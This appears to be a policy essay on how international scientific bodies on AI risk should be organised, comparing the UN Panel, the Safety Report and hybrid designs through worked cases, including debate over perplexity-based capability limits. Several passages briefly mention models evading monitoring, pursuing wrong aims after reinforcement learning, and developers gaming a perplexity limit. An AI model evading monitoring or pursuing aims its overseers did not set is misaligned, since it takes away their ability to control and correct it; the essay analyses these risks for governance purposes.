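In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues made a detailed case for two bodies, after a workshop with experts on AI and international relations. They thought a single report would face conflicting demands. Many governments care at least as much about sharing in AI's benefits as about the risks of its most advanced forms, so they may ignore a report that covers only those risks. Each extra topic slows the writing and gives delegations something else to dispute. The report's writers also have to choose between peer-reviewed research, which is more reliable, and the newest evidence, which companies often keep to themselves.

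Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the work between the UN and a separate international body. The UN would produce a broad report every few years on the risks and benefits of AI, and governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC. The other body would report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control that text, and policymakers would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues thought this would free the scientists to publish forecasts and scenarios, which could easily become political if governments helped draft them.

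*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, supports the same division because leaving everything to the UN could be too slow. The IPCC took almost a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report. When the article appeared in 2024, some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years.

The annual report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues considered three, none of them clearly the best. The OECD had the most experience with yearly expert reports, but its members are mostly rich, Western-aligned countries, and China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies, had a wider reach but less reliable funding. The national AI safety institutes knew the technology well but came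 from a small group of friendly countries.

The proposal was to keep the two reports linked but separate. The UN could formally request the annual report as an input, and the two bodies could attend each other's meetings and share advisers. But neither should have to wait for the other to publish, or change a finding to make the reports match. The UN should also consult other sources on advanced AI, because countries with no part in the annual report might reject a UN report that relied on it.

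Formal ties may not matter much, though. Pouget and colleagues mention the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. The UN drew on it without any formal arrangement because it was good and dealt with a question people were asking.

### What governments built

Governments ended up with two reports, but they divided the work differently from how Pouget and colleagues proposed. Scientists control the text of both reports, and nobody has set up the slow process in which officials and scientists write together. Government nominees see drafts of only the Safety Report, whose successor Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep at a distance from governments.

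Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of UN panel, fearing that a purely scientific process might water down the material on AI risks and still fail to win governments' acceptance. The first fear has not come true. The UN Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, and Tucker and colleagues complained that it gave catastrophic risk too much attention. The second looks better founded, although the Panel has only just started. Pouget and colleagues also conceded that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

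The two reports now overlap heavily. Both describe what frontier models can do, how people might lose control of them, and which safeguards work. Bengio also has a leading role in both.

Some of this overlap is useful. The Safety Report gave the UN Panel a head start on its first report, and since neither body has a secure future, having both provides some protection if one is lost. The wasteful part is asking busy experts to summarise the same studies of AI capabilities twice a year for the same ministries.

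The UN Panel could take most of its description of capabilities from the Safety Report and spend the time saved on employment, development and how well AI laws work. Its members come from every region, which is an advantage on those subjects. They would still have to check the borrowed material, or countries not involved in the Safety Report could fairly object.

### One body with two speeds

Another option was to put both the formal body and the faster panels inside the UN. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out the Oxford design in full, four months before the General Assembly created the UN Panel. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms, and the council would approve the experts and the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry would draft that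 report. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.

The working groups would produce the faster reports. Each would report every six months and write extra reports on urgent topics chosen by its chair. The group could publish a preliminary version of a report as soon as its members approved it. States would vote only on the annual report.

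Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but an amendment would need two-thirds of the votes. If all 40 states voted, 14 could block an amendment and protect the scientists' wording. The final report would need the same majority, so 14 states could also reject the whole report, or threaten to unless the scientists changed a passage. Letting the committee publish its own text after a rejection would remove most of that threat.

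Morse and colleagues also wanted the UK's AI Security Institute to be vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, which would have made it easier to coordinate the group's work with the Safety Report or even combine the two. They would have let up to three people with ties to industry or campaign groups join each working group, but kept company employees off the committee above. Under this design, the company employees now on the UN Panel could have helped to assess the evidence but not to draft the main report.

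The General Assembly chose a single tier of 40 experts instead. This made the Panel simpler and cheaper, but gave governments no stage at which to object to a draft.

### Devices that an existing body could add

One way a commission could also become faster without a new founding text is to call a task group together at short notice. Choosing people causes much of the delay, so the commission would keep a list of experts who had already declared their interests and signed confidentiality agreements. Three to five of them could start within days and disband once they had reported. They would have the commission's backing, which an improvised panel lacks. The UN Panel's thematic briefs serve a similar purpose but are less suitable for confidential material.

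Expiry dates would help because findings go out of date at different speeds. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every 4.6 months. If readers can tolerate a measurement of this length being half the true value, the panel should set it to expire after 4.6 months. A finding about how quickly firms reorganise around a new technology might last for years. An expired finding would need review but would not necessarily be wrong. Politicians might still use the date as an excuse to ignore an old warning, so the panel would need a quick way to renew findings that still held.

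Governments could also accept a duty to reply to reports, as British ministers already must reply to the Climate Change Committee. The General Assembly could ask states to say within six months which findings they accepted and what they planned to do. It could not punish a state that did not reply, and many replies would be bland. But even a bland reply requires an official to read the report, and journalists could later compare the reply with what the government did.

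Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, possibly a national AI safety institute, handle confidential data. It would collect test results and usage figures from companies, then combine and anonymise them before passing them to scientists. Companies might get some legal protection in return for providing accurate information.

### An unreleased model with a dangerous capability

Suppose a company discovers that one of its unreleased models can break into well-defended hospital networks. The table shows how the news would travel under three arrangements.

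| Arrangement | Who first learns of it outside the company | When | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal commission | Its members, along with the public | When the company discloses it; a brief might follow seven to twelve weeks later | Nobody |
| Light panel | Reviewers whom the company has invited | Possibly within days | Nobody outside the company |
| Hybrid with a reporting law | A regulator and a small task group | By a legal deadline | The regulator |

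The timing in the first row comes from the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident. Details that could help an attacker also shouldn't go to forty people in many countries, so a commission should get an account later, with those details removed.

A light panel does better only if the company has already given it access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an example of what outsiders without access miss. Data on Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. It also ruled out the possibility that progress had been steady apart from one jump, which someone who looked only at the company's public models could still have argued.

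The hybrid depends on a law that forces the company to report. Amodei has proposed one for the United States, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies would assess a model's risks before training, internal use and release, and would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Such a law would do more good in this case than either kind of panel, because it would cover the months when a model exists but the public has not heard of it.

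A commission would be most useful before an emergency. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to notify each other of AI incidents, but they still have to define what counts as an incident and decide which ones to report, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. The UN Panel, which has members from both countries, could describe the kinds of incident that have occurred and how severe they were. The two governments would decide which ones states must report.

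Britain has shown how quickly an expert body can advise a government when it works for that government directly. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and on the day of the letter he announced a cabinet committee on AI. Most countries have no such institute, and Burnham's offer to share the British one's expertise might help them sooner than a new international panel would.

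### A long dispute about jobs

Speed matters much less if economists argue for five years about whether AI is pushing young people out of work. They already disagree about a fall in young workers' employment that appears in American data but hardly at all in Danish data. Both results could be right, because the two labour markets differ.

A light panel of five economists could explain to a labour minister within three months why the studies disagree. That would be valuable the first time, but in later years the minister would mainly need comparable data from more countries, which a small panel has no good way to get. The convener might also have picked economists who already favoured one side.

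A formal commission has an advantage here because it lasts. Its first report could set out what each side expects to see by the third year. One side might predict that the fall among young workers will spread to people in their thirties, or appear later in countries where firms adopted AI later. National statistical offices could then collect the same figures, and by the third report the minister would know which predictions had failed.

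Government involvement might make this harder. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* warns that labour and economic questions touch competing national interests and can complicate global discussions. A country that expected to look bad in a comparison might try to keep that comparison out of the report, so scientists should choose the indicators.

A hybrid would add short updates between the main reports. In the Oxford design, the working group on AI's effects would have covered the labour market every six months, and the OECD could do something similar alongside its regular economic reports. Most updates would probably leave the main finding unchanged, so the gain over a formal commission would be small.

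None of the three arrangements would require anyone to act unless governments had agreed to reply. A useful reply would commit a ministry in advance, for example to pay for more retraining if the fall spread to older workers. Otherwise, ministers could keep waiting for better evidence.

### Agreed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could change as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce them and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

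They want to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Suppose a text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call its loss, is

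−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower number means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using its internal code as the test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a 37% probability. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A more recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics scored 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

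Perplexity is attractive because it tracks general progress without requiring anyone to guess which dangerous ability will come next. Pachocki would set a first limit and let developers cross it only after a concrete advance in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He admits that scores are hard to compare across companies, do not correspond to any useful task, miss progress made after pretraining and have an unknown lowest value. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

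Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three problems with limits based on loss. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

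| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with a perplexity limit. They still think such a limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development.

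The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

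These objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. But Pachocki had already asked for other measurements alongside it, so the two companies mostly disagree about how much weight to give it.

A light panel could have produced this exchange, and a few experts with no mandate in effect acted as one, publishing the main weaknesses of OpenAI's statement within four days of its release. But the exchange is not binding. Most of the data came from the two companies, which would both be subject to the limit, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

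A formal commission could bring American and Chinese scientists together to compare the possible measures and explain what each one misses. But the UN Panel could not recommend a limit. Its next annual report, due by May 2027, may also come too late for the first limit, since Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

In a hybrid, states would agree once that a developer reaching a set limit must stop until it has shown its safeguards to a national regulator. A small technical group would set the limit and revise it often, much as the parties to the ozone treaty can adjust their limits without a new treaty. The commission would check each year whether the quantity being limited still tracked the danger.

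Secret test texts would not prevent cheating, because companies under this rule would want a bad score. Inspectors would have to look at how developers trained their models, so the technical group would need people inside the companies.

Frequent revision matters whichever measure governments choose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals, most of which limit the amount of computation used in training because officials can detect and count it. One proposal has states review the limit at least once a year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is below the threshold that California's vetoed SB 1047 would initially have used.

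The hybrid seems the best of the three designs for this case, but states would have to agree on the rule first. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency, but admits that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit that November. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain also needs the support of the United States and China.

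Chinese experts have so far rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals, according to Xataka. Kaplan's proposal to measure how well models evade monitoring is closer to Gao's position than a cap on perplexity is, so negotiators may do better to start there.

### Objections to hybrids

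Hybrids need more resources than a single body, mostly experts' time. The working groups in the Oxford design would need 60 to 80 people, meeting every two weeks, in addition to the main committee. The UN Panel already relies on donations, and Pouget and colleagues worry that safety institutes might have to pull staff from other core work to help with an international report. These demands are a good argument against founding another large institution, but expiry dates and short briefs need very few resources.

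The same few experts may also end up writing both bodies' reports. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the share of AI PhDs who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, while over 70% went to industry. Two bodies that both prefer people without company ties would recruit from a small pool.

Shared authors make the second report a weaker check on the first. If each report has a 10% chance of getting an important point wrong, two independent teams will both get it wrong 1% of the time. If the same people write both, the chance that both are wrong could be close to 10%. Barring anyone from leading both bodies would help, although either the UN Panel or the Safety Report would then lose Bengio.

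When two reports contradict each other, readers may not know why. For example, the Safety Report and the UN Panel have used different doubling times for the length of tasks that AI can complete. Newer data probably explain much of the difference, but a minister could easily mistake it for a disagreement among scientists. The two teams could publish a short joint note saying whether their findings differ because of dates, scope or judgement. They should not agree on a single figure just to look consistent, because ministers need to know about real disagreements.

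Governments can also quote whichever report suits them. One that wants more investment could cite the UN Panel on development, and one that wants regulation could cite the Safety Report on risk. Governments already do this with different passages of the same report, so a merger would not stop them. A duty to reply to both reports would make selective quoting easier to spot, but the governments most inclined to do it are the least likely to accept that duty. The United States, which has opposed the UN Panel and reportedly did not back the second Safety Report, may not feel obliged to reply to either.
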